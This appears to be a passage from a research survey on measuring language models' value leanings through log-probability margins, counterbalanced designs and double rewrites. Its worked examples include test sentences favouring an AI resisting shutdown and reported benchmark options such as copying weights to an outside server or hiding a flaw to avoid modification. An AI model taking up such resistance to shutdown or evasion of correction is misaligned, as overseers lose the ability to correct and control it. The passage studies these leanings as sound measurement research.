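Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested how contested terms affect models' answers. They wrote matched questions on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, changing only those terms. One question asks whether the United Kingdom should provide military aid. One version refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

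Ten models answered each question five times in two formats. In one, they rated their agreement on a five-point scale. In the other, they wrote up to 50 words, and three of the ten models rated the stance of every reply. The effect is the difference in average stance between one side's terms and the other's.

All ten models shifted towards the side whose terms the prompt used, in both formats. The shifts averaged 0.74 points and ranged from 0.16 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 1.55 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, both on the agreement scale. Across models, the shift averaged 1.10 points for questions about Gaza and 0.28 for questions about immigration.

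Swapping the terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs on the agreement scale and the other two in at most 0.9%. The reversal rate for written answers is less certain because it depended on which model rated them. For the open-weight models, it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across the three raters, although the average shifts were similar.

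Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that the swapped terms do not always mean the same thing. Calling the war "unprovoked" is a claim about who is to blame for it, and someone could consistently support aid to the victim of an unprovoked attack while opposing aid in other wars. The experiment therefore shows sensitivity to loaded wording, but some of that sensitivity may be a reasonable response to a different description.

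It also measured the answers of instruction-trained models, so its effect sizes cannot be converted into log-probabilities. A base model could still show a similar dependence, because people with different stances use a given style at different rates. Suppose a researcher replaces "shut down" with "killed" in both sentences of the tight pair. The sentences still match in length, and the new word is equally rare in both. But people who write about AI systems being "killed" may be more sympathetic to resistance, which would move the margin towards "resist". Testing the same pair with "shut down", "switched off" and "killed" would show how much the result depends on the term.

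### Hedges added to a fixed claim

No published experiment seems to have added a hedge, a polite phrase or informal wording to a sentence that takes a stance and measured the change in a base model's log-probability. The test would be easy to run. For hedging, a researcher could put "probably" before the verb in each sentence of the tight pair and score each sentence with and without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hedge lowers the accepting sentence's log-probability by 6 units and the resisting sentence's by 4. Hedging only the accepting sentence would then move the margin 6 units towards resistance. Hedging both would still move it 2 units in that direction, because the hedge fits the resisting sentence better. An experiment on a few hundred pairs could show whether the shift from hedging both sentences is usually small enough to ignore.

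The closest experiment with this design concerns factual answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked instruction-trained models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with phrases such as "I'm not sure" added to one answer, both or neither. The table shows how often two of the models chose the correct answer.

| Hedged answer | Llama-3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
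| Neither | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| Correct answer only | 46.8% | 88.3% |
| Incorrect answer only | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Both | 78.9% | 93.1% |

Hedging only the correct answer reduced Llama's accuracy by 30 points. Hedging both answers brought average accuracy back to about its original level, but 22.1% of Llama's individual verdicts still changed. Matching the hedges therefore removed the bias towards one side but left single comparisons unreliable. If the same is true of pairs of sentences expressing opposed values, a large set of equally hedged pairs could give a usable average even if no single pair is reliable.

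The effect may not have the same direction in base models. The models above were judging which answer was better, and they penalized expressions of confidence too, though less. A base model predicts text, and a hedge may be expected in some kinds of document. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) inserted 50 expressions such as "I think it's" and "I'm sure it's" into factual questions. Accuracy varied by more than 80% between expressions, and was 7% lower with expressions of high certainty than with expressions of low certainty. The paper also found that, in a popular collection of training text, uncertain expressions tend to accompany answers on question-and-answer websites, while certain ones tend to accompany questions. A hedge can therefore change the register that a model infers, as well as the strength of the claim.

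Brazilek and Dunn (2026) used base models in *Assert, don't describe*, but the hedges were in the training text. They built pairs of short passages about animals, one with hedges and one without, and trained copies of two base models on 100 passages of one kind or the other. They then scored two prepared answers to each of 50 questions. One favoured animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion.

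Copies trained on hedged passages favoured the welfare answer by a smaller margin than copies trained on assertive ones. The difference was 0.142 units per token for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.095 for Mistral 7B, or 18% and 16% of those models' margins before the extra training. Concrete sensory detail, a form of specificity, also reduced the margin, by 0.064 and 0.072. Emotional words increased it by 0.171 in Llama, but the increase of 0.043 in Mistral was not statistically significant. These results concern what models learn from each kind of wording, so they don't show how a hedged, detailed or emotional sentence would score.

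In an earlier version of the same study, Brazilek and Dunn measured how well the trained models predicted questions about animal welfare, and both hedging and moral vocabulary seemed to have strong effects. These effects nearly disappeared once the paired passages shared most of their animal-welfare vocabulary. The earlier passages had differed in topic words as well as in hedging, and the models had learned those topic words.

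For the final test, Brazilek and Dunn matched the two answers closely in vocabulary and to within an average of 1.3 tokens in length. Before any extra training, both base models preferred the welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. This preference may partly reflect sentence structure, because the welfare answers still tend to be plainer statements, while the opposing ones contain more concessions. Like a hedge, a concession may lower a sentence's probability whatever stance it accompanies. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge the imbalance and recommend balancing sentence structure in future.

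### Politeness and register

Politeness is hard to add without adding anything else. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) rewrote the messages of AI agents playing a game in which they vote to eliminate suspects. A blunt message tells another player to "vote to execute P2 today". The friendly version begins "let's stick together on this one and", then makes the same recommendation for the same reason. It has seven more words and appeals to loyalty. In a likelihood test, the extra words would lower the score even if politeness had no effect.

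One remedy is to compare the polite version with a neutral rewording of similar length, because an effect of rewording in general could otherwise look like an effect of politeness. The same study uses neutral paraphrases as this control. It generates five candidates, discards any that barely differ from the original, and picks the remaining one closest to the original in word frequency, then in number of sentences, then in length.

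Most experiments on politeness change the user's question and count correct answers. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), for example, put each question to three models in neutral, very polite and very rude versions. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Llama was the most sensitive model, with results that varied by 11.5% across tones. Neither measure shows which of two stances a polite wording would favour.

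*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how much different kinds of user pushback changed models' answers to moral questions. Insults and bare expressions of doubt had an average effect of 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 12 to 13 points for opposing opinions. Rudeness alone therefore seems to matter less than disagreement, but exact wording could matter more than either. Two wordings of the same hedged objection differed by 20.2 points in their effect on one model, Sonnet 5. A similar rewording of stated opinions changed their effect by at most one point in eight of ten models. Testing only one hedge or polite phrase could therefore give a misleading estimate for the whole category.

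Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) provide the most relevant evidence on register in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They used a language model to reword 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four other models then gave verdicts on who was at fault. Minor edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the same model was given the same text again.

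Retelling the story in the first or third person, without the forum's vocabulary, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Two reviewers read a sample of 100 retellings and agreed that all of them kept the original moral conflict. The retelling changed both point of view and register, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found a similar sensitivity in medicine. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes in language style affected models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

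Verdicts in the Reddit experiment changed most often in morally ambiguous cases, especially when nobody was clearly to blame. Value pairs tend to concern questions people disagree about, so they may also be unusually sensitive to register. A sentence on its own also gives a base model much less information than a full story does, so the wording is the main clue to what kind of document it belongs to and who might be writing.

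## Counterbalanced designs and comparisons between models

The effect of a hedge or a polite phrase varies with its exact wording and with the model, so a researcher can't subtract a standard amount for it. Counterbalancing works without knowing the amount. The researcher uses the phrase equally often on both sides of the value contrast and averages the results so that its effects cancel.

### Two stances in two styles

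Suppose a researcher states each of two stances once plainly and once with a hedge, and a base model gives the four sentences these illustrative log-probabilities.

| | Plain | Hedged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance A | −30 | −38 | −34 |
| Stance B | −33 | −37 | −35 |
| Margin (A minus B) | +3 | −1 | +1 |

B scores 5 units higher than A when only A is hedged, and A scores 7 units higher than B when only B is hedged. Each result combines the effect of the stance with that of the hedge, which lowers a sentence's score by an average of 6 units. The hedge lowers A's score in the first comparison and B's in the second, so averaging A's two margins (−5 and +7) removes its effect and leaves A ahead by 1 unit.

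That average is correct, but it doesn't show that hedging lowers stance A's score by 8 units and stance B's by only 4. The difference of 4 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. The margin in each style equals the average margin plus or minus half the interaction, which here gives 1 + 2 = 3 for plain wording and 1 − 2 = −1 for hedged wording. Whenever half the interaction is larger than the average margin, the model favours opposite stances in the two styles. Here it favours A in plain wording and B in hedged wording, so "favours A by 1" is not accurate for either style.

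Whether the researcher notices the reversal depends on how they pair the sentences. If half the pairs compare hedged A with plain B and the other half compare plain A with hedged B, the results are −5 and +7. A hedge that lowered the scores of both stances by exactly 6 units would give the same results with no reversal. Only pairs that match in style, plain with plain and hedged with hedged, reveal the interaction.

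Interactions also take more data to measure. If the two margins have independent random errors, averaging them halves the error variance, while subtracting one from the other doubles it. The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average, and the researcher needs four times as many claims to estimate it equally precisely. The average also gives both styles equal weight, which was misleading in the earlier example of policy prose and forum posts.

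Each two-level feature doubles the number of sentences in the design, so crossing all seven surface features takes 128 versions of each stance, or 256 sentences per claim. Standard fractional designs balance all seven features with only 16 of these sentences, but the researcher then can't separate many of the possible interactions from one another. Some versions may also be impossible to write, since adding a hedge usually adds tokens too.

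### Combinations that nobody writes

Counterbalancing needs a natural sentence for every combination of stance and style. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model leans towards consideration or intimidation, and tries to balance politeness. Considerate sentences can be courteous or blunt, but threats are much harder to write courteously than bluntly. "Would you kindly hand over the money, as I should so regret having to hurt you" sounds like a line from a film villain, so adding politeness changes the kind of document the sentence seems to come from as well as its tone.

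Suppose the considerate sentences score −30 when courteous and −34 when blunt, and the threats score −48 when courteous and −33 when blunt. The margin in favour of consideration is then +18 in the courteous style and −1 in the blunt style, for an average of +8.5. Although the design is balanced, nearly all of this average comes from the low score of the courteous threat, a sentence that hardly anyone would write.

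If the researcher leaves out only the courteous threat, politeness becomes a confound again. The researcher can instead drop the courteous style for both stances and limit the conclusion to blunt wording, or balance a different feature that sounds natural with both stances. Readers would catch most of these cases if they rated how natural each sentence sounds before any are scored. Courtesy may also be part of the value being tested, as warmth is part of kindness, and in that case the researcher should not balance it.

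### Reversing the question

A researcher can also counterbalance the question. If a model gives the word "freedom" a high probability in every context, "freedom" will rank highly as an answer to both "What is the greatest thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?" A leaning towards freedom as a value should instead raise the word's probability after the first question and lower it after the second.

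An earlier study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian et al., 2025), used this idea to rank tokens by their score as answers to a question about the best thing minus their score as answers to the reversed question, about the worst thing. Words such as "joy", "happiness" and "love" ranked near the top for most of the ten reward models. For one Llama-based model, "pizza" ranked first, and "bacon" and "tacos" also ranked highly. Subtracting the score for the reversed question removes a word's general advantage, but the difference can still reflect any kind of liking, including a liking for food.

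In the later study of inherited value biases, Christian and colleagues applied reversed questions to base models. They compared two categories of words from a dictionary compiled and validated by psychologists. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friendship", concern relationships. The 27 positive questions combined three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good") with three endings ("ever", "in the world" and "of all time") and three ways of requesting a one-word answer. Another 27 used "worst", "most terrible" and "most bad". For each question, the researchers ranked 82 nouns by log-probability and took the median rank of each category.

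Each step of the design removes a different confound:

| Step | Confound removed |
|---|---|
| Use only words that are single tokens in both models | Length, and differences in how the two tokenizers split words |
| Use only nouns in lower case | Grammatical fit and capitalization |
| Rank the words and take the median of each category | Differences in how much probability each model leaves for these words, and the influence of one very common word |
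| Ask the question in 27 ways | Dependence on a single phrasing |
| Score the same words in both models | Word frequency and other features that affect both models equally |
| Reverse the question | Any advantage a word has in one model whatever the question |

The restriction to nouns matters more for base models than for reward models, which are less sensitive to whether an answer is grammatical. It also shrinks the word list from 963 entries to 162, only 82 of which are in both vocabularies.

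After the positive questions, agency words ranked higher in the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B and communion words ranked higher in the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, as described earlier. Both differences reversed after the negative questions. This three-way interaction between word category, question and model was significant (F(1,208) = 43.2, p < 0.001). The instruction-trained versions of the two models showed the same pattern (F(1,208) = 58.3).

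The arithmetic resembles the two-by-two example, except that the average is now the nuisance and the interaction is the quantity of interest. The difference between the two models is a general part plus a value part after "greatest", and the general part minus the value part after "worst". Suppose agency words have an advantage of 1.5 units in Llama over Gemma whatever the question, and Llama's leaning towards agency adds 0.5 units after "greatest" and subtracts 0.5 after "worst". The difference is then +2 after "greatest" and +1 after "worst", so it shrinks without changing sign. The sign did change for agency and communion, so the part that depends on the question was larger than the general part.

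The test's 208 degrees of freedom are the 216 median ranks (27 wordings, two kinds of question, two categories and two models) minus the eight group averages, so the units of analysis are wordings of the question, not words or models. The low p-value is therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing, but much weaker evidence that other agency words, or other models from the same families, would behave the same way. The 27 wordings are also close variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 27 unrelated wordings would.

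Stock phrases could still confound the comparison if they contain the question's own words. The biblical phrase "the greatest of these is love" could make "love" more likely after "greatest" but not after "worst", and this effect could be larger in one model if its training text contains more religious writing. Varying the adjectives reduces this risk somewhat, because few well-known phrases contain wording like "the most good thing of all time".

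The result is also only relative. Llama leans further towards agency than Gemma does, but both models could still prefer communion. The reward models showed a similar pattern. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

### Words that rank highly after both questions

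Christian and colleagues also gave the ten reward models words from a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. After the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. A researcher who used only the positive questions could have reported five differences in values.

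The negative questions supported only the difference for care, which reversed, as the differences for agency and communion had. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so the Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as both the greatest and the worst thing. The difference for fairness after the negative questions did not reach the study's corrected significance threshold.

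This suggests that the models differ in how readily they score authority, loyalty and sanctity words highly in general. Word frequency, register or the prominence of a topic could cause that. For example, a model trained on many arguments about authority might score it highly as an answer to both questions. The models could still differ in values, as in the invented example where the difference fell from +2 to +1, but the direction of the results doesn't establish that they do. These results come from reward models. The test of base-model log-probabilities covered only agency and communion, so it is unknown whether the results for authority, loyalty and sanctity would fail to reverse there too.

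### Ranking the whole vocabulary by the difference between two models

A prepared word list can only reveal differences that its compilers thought of, so Christian and colleagues compared two models' probabilities for every token in their shared vocabulary. The simplest measure is the log ratio, log q − log p, where p is the token's probability in the first model and q is its probability in the second. Reward training that keeps a model close to its starting point changes each token's log-probability in proportion to the reward, apart from a constant. The log ratio can therefore be read as the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

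In practice, very improbable tokens dominate this measure. If a meaningless fragment has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other, its log ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log ratio of only 1.4. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

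MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The word now scores 0.35 and the fragment about 0.000000003. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of every score, which would not hold if the weight came from only one model. The measure also did best at recovering words that the researchers had boosted in an altered copy of Gemma.

They applied it to the instruction-trained models with the question about the greatest thing ever. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B, with a score of 0.50. The token most distinctive of Gemma was the pair of asterisks that begins bold text, at −0.51, followed by "Love" at −0.39. The tokens most characteristic of Llama included "Un" and "Cur", which are probably the beginnings of longer words that a search of single tokens cannot identify. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the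 researchers tested.

The weighting suits one-word answers but not whole sentences. A sentence with a log-probability of −30 is about 3,000 times as probable as one with −38, so it would receive a far larger weight. Short sentences made of common words would dominate the results, which is the bias the comparison is meant to avoid. For value sentences, it is safer to subtract one model's margin from the other's without weights and to use only sentences that both models could plausibly produce.

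### What cancels when two models score the same sentences

The log-probability that a model M gives a sentence s can be divided into three parts:

LP(M, s) = i(s) + g(M) + r(M, s)

Here i(s) is what the sentence's wording contributes in any model, g(M) is how high the model scores sentences in general, and r(M, s) is whatever is specific to that model and that sentence. Taking a margin removes g(M), because both sentences have the same model. Subtracting the second model's margin from the first's then removes i(s), because both models have the same sentences. What remains for sentences A and B is:

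[r(1, A) − r(1, B)] − [r(2, A) − r(2, B)]

Wording effects that are the same in two models cancel when the models are compared, even if the effects are large and nobody has measured them. If a rare word lowers a sentence's score by six units in both models, the difference between their scores stays the same. This is the main advantage of comparing models, and it means that items that would be useless for measuring one model's leaning can still detect a change in it.

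A difference in values is part of r, but so is every other difference in how the models respond to the two sentences. For example, if each of the twelve extra words in the loose shutdown pair lowers the log-likelihood by 2 units in a small model and by 1.8 in a larger one that predicts text better, the larger model's margin will be 2.4 units more favourable to acceptance even if the models have the same values. Tjuatja and colleagues found that corrections for word frequency also vary with model size. Badly matched pairs can therefore still distort a comparison between two models, especially if the models differ in size.

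Style causes a similar problem. Suppose one model learned from more policy documents and the other from more forum posts. The first will give a higher score to a formally worded sentence about shutdown, whichever stance the sentence expresses. If the sentences that express acceptance of shutdown are more formal, the first model will seem more accepting of it. A researcher can check for this by scoring formal and informal versions of neutral sentences, such as announcements of opening hours, with both models. If formal wording also raises the first model's scores more than the second's, at least some of the apparent difference in values probably comes from style.

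The form and amount of training text can affect results even when the value being taught is the same. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to show compassion for animals. One copy learned from documents such as institutional reports, and another from questions with compassionate answers. On a fixed set of 26 questions, with another model grading the replies, the first scored 77% and the second 40%. But the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training text and the answers only about 0.19 million, so the gap could come from the format, the amount or both. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe the experiment as a comparison of two whole training procedures.

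A small amount of late training can also outweigh a large amount of earlier training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a trading company whose dispatchers either follow a charter of rules or seek the highest profit. They trained two copies of a base model, each on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher. They then trained both copies on 8,192 decisions where the two motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on decisions where the motives conflict. The copy trained on documents about charter-following dispatchers followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other copy chose profit 92% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 decisions instead favoured the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%.

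This complicates the comparison between Llama and Gemma, which differ in training text, tokenizer, size and developer. The comparison shows that the models differ on agency and communion, but it can't identify the cause. The difference could reflect values common throughout each model's training text, or it could come from a small, unusual portion that one developer added near the end of training.

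### Models that differ only in documents about AI

The experiment by Tice and colleagues, described earlier, can identify a cause because their models share an architecture and tokenizer and differ only in the text about AI they were trained on. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices in the base models. The researchers wrote documents for the scenarios in the article questions but none for those in the textbook questions.

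| Change to the training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Documents about aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Documents about aligned AI added only at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

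Each prompt stated that the model was an AI, described a scenario, listed an aligned and a misaligned action as options A and B, and ended just before the answer letter. The scores come from the model's choice between two single letters, not from comparing the likelihoods of two value sentences, so an option's length added no terms to its score. The wording could still influence the choice, since both options were in the model's context.

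Every question appeared in four formats, and each format had one version with the aligned action listed first and another with it listed second. The reported rate is the average over all eight versions. Base models often favour one letter, but counterbalancing the order cancels this bias, so a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%.

The baseline of 45% is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that chose at random would score 50%, and the unmodified model had the strongest preference for one position of any model tested. Its score could reflect a real balance between aligned and misaligned leanings, or mostly an inability to tell the options apart. The fall to 9% is much clearer evidence, because neither guessing nor a preference for one position can produce it. The error bars show variation across the eight versions of the prompt but not across training runs, since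 the researchers could afford only one run per condition. Small differences, such as that between 44.7% and 50.8%, therefore deserve less confidence than large ones.

The wording of the options was not counterbalanced. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions. It was instructed to make the misaligned action look advantageous, but it was not instructed to match the two options in length or phrasing. In many of the published examples, the aligned option admits a cost with "even though", while the misaligned option gives a reason with "since". In one, the AI can report a flaw "even though it might result in modifications" or keep quiet "since being maximally helpful is clearly good".

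All of the models answered the same questions, so a fixed tendency to choose or avoid "even though" would cancel out when the models are compared, unless the added documents changed that tendency.

### Whether the documents' style contributed

The researchers used the same instructions for both sets of documents, asking for a paper, news article, lecture, textbook chapter, story or film summary in which an AI takes one action and rejects the other. They changed only which action the AI took. Each set had about 2,800 documents per question. Because the two sets are so closely matched in form, it is better to compare them with each other than to compare one with the baseline. If the form of the documents or their focus on AI had caused the effect, both sets would have moved the rate in the same direction. When the researchers added the documents only at the end of training, the rates for the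 article questions were 73.5% and 0.9%, on opposite sides of the baseline. Most of the effect on these questions must therefore depend on what the AI systems in the documents do.

Some of the preference for the aligned action could still depend on the wording that accompanies it. The instructions for each document included the text of both options and asked for them to be paraphrased, so ideas such as accepting a drawback could carry over. In one published document, an AI that reports a security flaw regards the resulting audit as an acceptable drawback. A model trained on thousands of such documents might learn that AI systems choose whichever option is described with a drawback. The textbook questions don't rule this out, because the same model wrote them in the same way. To rule it out, the researchers could use a two-by-two design, adding options such as "Copy your weights to an outside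 server, even though your developers may object" and "Report the flaw, since this protects users", and check whether the model still prefers the aligned action. Accepting a drawback may also be part of what alignment means in these scenarios, in which case the overlap is not entirely a confound.

The form of training text seems to affect how much a model learns from it. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction about virtuous AI companions and characters, which reduced misaligned choices much less than the scenario documents did. They suggest the main reason may be that the scenario documents resembled the test questions, though the stories also contained less information about AI behaviour. Baines and colleagues controlled the amount of text more tightly and looked at two rules of the trading charter that the later training never demonstrated. In one model, compliance with these rules was 19%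 in copies trained on unrelated text and 53% in copies trained on documents that included examples of dispatchers following them. In another model, the figures were 26% and 37%. When the researchers replaced the examples with the same number of tokens of description, the gains were smaller in both models.

The topic of the documents can also have an effect, separately from the values they depict. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the documents from Tice and colleagues to train a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy received 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third neither. All three then had further training in reasoning but not in safety. On the original multiple-choice questions, they ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the first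 experiment.

The two copies trained on documents about AI scored similarly on all but two of the tests of open-ended conversation, and both did at least as well as the third copy on every one. In one of the two exceptions, a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the copy trained on documents about aligned AI. On tests in which the models carried out tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whichever behaviour they described. If the experiment had compared only the copy trained on documents about aligned AI with an untrained baseline, the improvement in conversation would have looked like an effect of the values in the documents.

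## Rewriting a sentence to change one property

A counterbalanced set needs several versions of every sentence, and a language model can write them quickly. The researcher gives the model a sentence and an instruction such as "make this oppose shutdown and change nothing else". The model should return a matched rewrite, which differs from the original only in that property. If the rewrite meets this condition, the difference between the two sentences' scores is the causal effect of the property.

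Models asked to change one property of a sentence also fix spelling, change the tone, or add and remove words. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for these extra changes in studies of reward models by rewriting every text twice. The method needs only a numerical score for each text, so researchers could also apply it to log-probabilities.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

Let W be the property under study, equal to 1 in texts that have it and 0 in texts that lack it, and let R be the score. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

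effect = average of [R(text with W = 1) − R(same text with W = 0)]

The two versions must match in everything except W, but a dataset normally contains only one of them. The naive method therefore compares the average score of texts that have the property with the average score of texts that lack it. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a naive estimate of the effect of sentiment will include the effect of the typos.

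Rewriting supplies the missing version of a sentence, but it introduces errors. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a reward model gave a film review full of typos a score of −7.6. The researchers asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review began with a vowel. It cut the opening words "It was", as intended, but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o then restored the opening words, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. The two rewrites differ only in how they begin, and comparing them gives an effect of zero.

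### The double rewrite

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Label each text as having the property or lacking it.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the text with the property switched.
3. Ask the model to rewrite that result with the property switched back.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the property from the score of the one with it. The original's score plays no part.
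5. Average these differences over all the texts.

Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of text y in which the property has the value w. The difference for a text that originally had the property is:

d = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text that originally lacked it, the difference is:

d = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average of the first kind estimates the effect among texts that had the property, and the average of the second kind estimates it among texts that didn't. The overall estimate weights each average by its group's share of the dataset. Reber and colleagues found that the two averages can differ substantially, so a study should report both.

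The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o can fix typos in only half of the texts, for example, as long as it does so equally often when adding the property and when removing it. The second is additivity, which means that the unintended changes raise or lower the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the property. If Z stands for the features that rewriting never alters and ξ for the unintended changes, the score must have this form:

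R = f(W, Z) + h(ξ)

Both rewrites then contain an h(ξ) term with the same average, so these terms cancel and the expected difference is f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), the effect of the property alone. Reber and colleagues describe the assumptions as sufficient conditions, so imperfect rewrites can in principle give a correct estimate, but a particular rewriter may not meet them.

### Tests with planted typos and unequal lengths

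To test the method where they knew the answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to the film reviews that started with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. As the proportion of misspelled words grew, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

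In a second test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that rates how positive a text is, and checked whether longer reviews get higher ratings. They selected about 9,000 reviews in several ways, from a balanced set to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly as the imbalance grew. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

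For real reward models, the naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for long answers came from other qualities of those answers. One model was designed to correct several biases in another, including a preference for length, but its improvement on length was smaller than the naive comparison implied.

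Length effects in base models may not shrink in the same way. A reward model's bias toward long answers is learned in training, whereas extra tokens lower a sentence's log-probability by definition, even when the researcher carefully matches everything else.

### Five features that reward models and model judges overvalue

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to study five features of chatbot answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 queries, rewrote each answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it again. Four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges chose between the two rewrites. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided the human preference.

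The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated positively with a reward model's preference (+0.36) and weakly negatively with human preference (−0.12).

The researchers then retrained the reward models on counterexamples. They took pairs of answers from existing training data, added one of the features to the answer people had rejected, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied by feature.

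| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. *BiasReducer* (2026), a later attempt to correct reward models, covers seven attributes and also uses rewrites that raise or lower most of them.

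These numbers don't carry over to base-model likelihood. Reward models and model judges rate quality, but a vague or flattering sentence could be common in the training text whatever its quality. Disagreement with people also has no clear equivalent in a value test, because the test has no correct answer.

The published instructions also show that a study can easily treat the two directions differently. The length instructions are symmetrical, since each one is to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. For vagueness, only the instruction for the second rewrite includes a requirement to keep the length roughly the same. The instruction printed for removing list structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy, which may just be a copying error. If GPT-4o did receive it, some of the answers meant to be unstructured may still have been lists.

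### The shutdown pair rewritten twice

The loose pair from the beginning shows what the method would do with value sentences. Its accepting sentence is "An AI should respect its operators' decision to shut it down, even when it may disagree", and its resisting sentence is "AI should fight shutdown". Suppose a rewriter receives each one and switches its stance twice. These rewrites are invented but plausible:

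- **From the accepting sentence:** "An AI system should resist its operators' decision to shut it down, especially when it disagrees", then "An AI system should accept its operators' decision to shut it down, even when it disagrees".
- **From the resisting sentence:** "AI systems should accept being shut down", then "AI systems should resist being shut down".

The second line happens to produce the tight pair. The table gives invented log-probabilities for all six sentences. Each margin is the accepting sentence's log-probability minus the resisting sentence's.

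| Starting sentence | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite margin | Double-rewrite margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | −58 | −52 | −49 | −6 | +3 |
| Resisting | −26 | −30 | −29 | −4 | −1 |

The naive margin between the two originals is −32, mostly because one is much longer. The single-rewrite margins average −5 and the double-rewrite margins average +1, so the apparent preference for resistance disappears. The change in the first row comes from the rewriter replacing "an AI" with "an AI system" and dropping "may". This smoother wording made the accepting sentence nine units more probable than the original without changing its stance.

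The pair in the first row still isn't perfectly matched. "Even when it disagrees" fits a sentence about acceptance, since disagreement is a reason not to comply, but a sentence about resistance needs "especially" or a similar word in place of "even". An instruction to change nothing else can't prevent this, because the original clause makes little sense with the opposite stance. The margin of +3 therefore includes the difference in probability between the two clauses.

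### Whether a rewriter treats both stances alike

Suppose the rewriter is biased against the view that AI systems should resist shutdown, and writes "should generally resist" whenever it has to express that view. If "generally" lowers a sentence's log-probability by four units, both double-rewrite margins rise by four and their average becomes +5. A third or fourth rewrite wouldn't help, since the rewriter would add the word every time. The first assumption rules out this kind of error, but there is good evidence that rewriters make similar ones.

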